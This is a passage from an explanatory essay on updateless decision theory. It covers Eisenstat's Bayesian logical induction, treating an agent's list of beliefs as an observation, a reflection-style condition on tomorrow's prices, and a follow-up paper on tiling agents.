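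The inductor's prices from a later day would be better, but someone has to choose the day. The parent would like the inductor to have factored 91 by then but not to have calculated the trillionth digit of pi. No day is right for every game, because knowing a fact may be harmful in one game and essential in another.

Demski and colleagues would prefer an agent that starts from early prices but acts as if it had updated whenever that helps. Updateless agents already behave this way in the version of the biased-coin game where Omega takes the demonstration tosses into account. Extending this behaviour to reasoning requires something that can serve as an observation when an agent has only been thinking.

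### Beliefs as observations

*Understanding Trust* proposes treating the agent's complete list of beliefs as its observation. A policy assigns an act to each possible list. A successor that has calculated the digit of pi has a different list from one that hasn't, so the policy can prescribe an act for each case.

To compare such policies, the agent needs a probability for each list of beliefs it might come to have. But on any given day an inductor prices only finitely many sentences, and a sentence stating all of those prices would be far longer than any sentence it has priced. The inductor therefore has no price for the statement that it will hold a particular list.

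Sam Eisenstat's *Bayesian Logical Induction*, which Demski and colleagues describe in an appendix, is an attempt to supply these missing probabilities. It calls a sentence small on a given day if the inductor's traders are dealing in it, and large otherwise. The prices of large sentences don't affect whether the program counts as a logical inductor, so Eisenstat is free to set them. The construction rounds prices so that only a finite number of lists are possible each day. It then gives each possible list, Q, a probability of being tomorrow's list, subject to the condition

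today's price of φ = Σ P(tomorrow's list is Q) · Q(φ)

where Q(φ) is the price of φ on list Q. For example, suppose "the trillionth digit is even" has a price of 0.5 today, and tomorrow it will have a price of either 0.9 or 0.3. The condition requires a probability of one third for the list with the higher price, because ⅓ × 0.9 + ⅔ × 0.3 = 0.5. The same probabilities have to work for every other sentence on the lists.

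This resembles van Fraassen's Reflection principle, in that today's beliefs are the average of the beliefs the agent may hold tomorrow. It also makes a change of mind look like ordinary updating. Tomorrow, the agent conditions on its list being Q, and its new prices are the ones on Q. UDT can then treat the possible lists as it treats the possible outcomes of a coin flip.

Demski and colleagues point out that the condition is too easy to satisfy. An agent meets it by being certain that tomorrow's prices will match today's. The agent would then give zero probability to any change and have no sensible way to weigh policies that respond to one. This certainty would probably also conflict with the agent's beliefs about small sentences. The construction therefore needs further conditions.

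The paper suggests two conditions. The first is that estimates of quantities should be consistent with each other, so that the expected value of A + B is the expected value of A plus that of B. The second, which Soto proposed, is that an agent that believes a general statement should also believe its particular instances, even when these are large sentences. Both are meant to extend what the agent knows about small sentences to large ones, including sentences about what would happen if it responded to a certain list with a certain act. Demski and colleagues conjecture that some version of these conditions would let UDT 1.0 work for an agent with limited computing power. They haven't proved it, and an earlier attempt by Soto and Demski produced a version of UDT that they don't consider very good.

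*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, the follow-up to Theorem 3, builds on this proposal with an agent that uses a Bayesian logical inductor. The paper's proofs assume the two extra conditions that Demski and colleagues had conjectured would help, so they don't show that an agent with those properties can be built.

Its agent is also updateless in a weaker sense than the parent in the mugging would want. In each round, it judges all of its responses by that round's estimates, which improve as it learns. The earlier and later stages agree because they both use these estimates rather than the original prior. Once the agent has settled that the trillionth digit of pi is odd, its estimates give no weight to an even digit, so paying Omega is worth −$100. The agent will refuse without wanting to rewrite itself.
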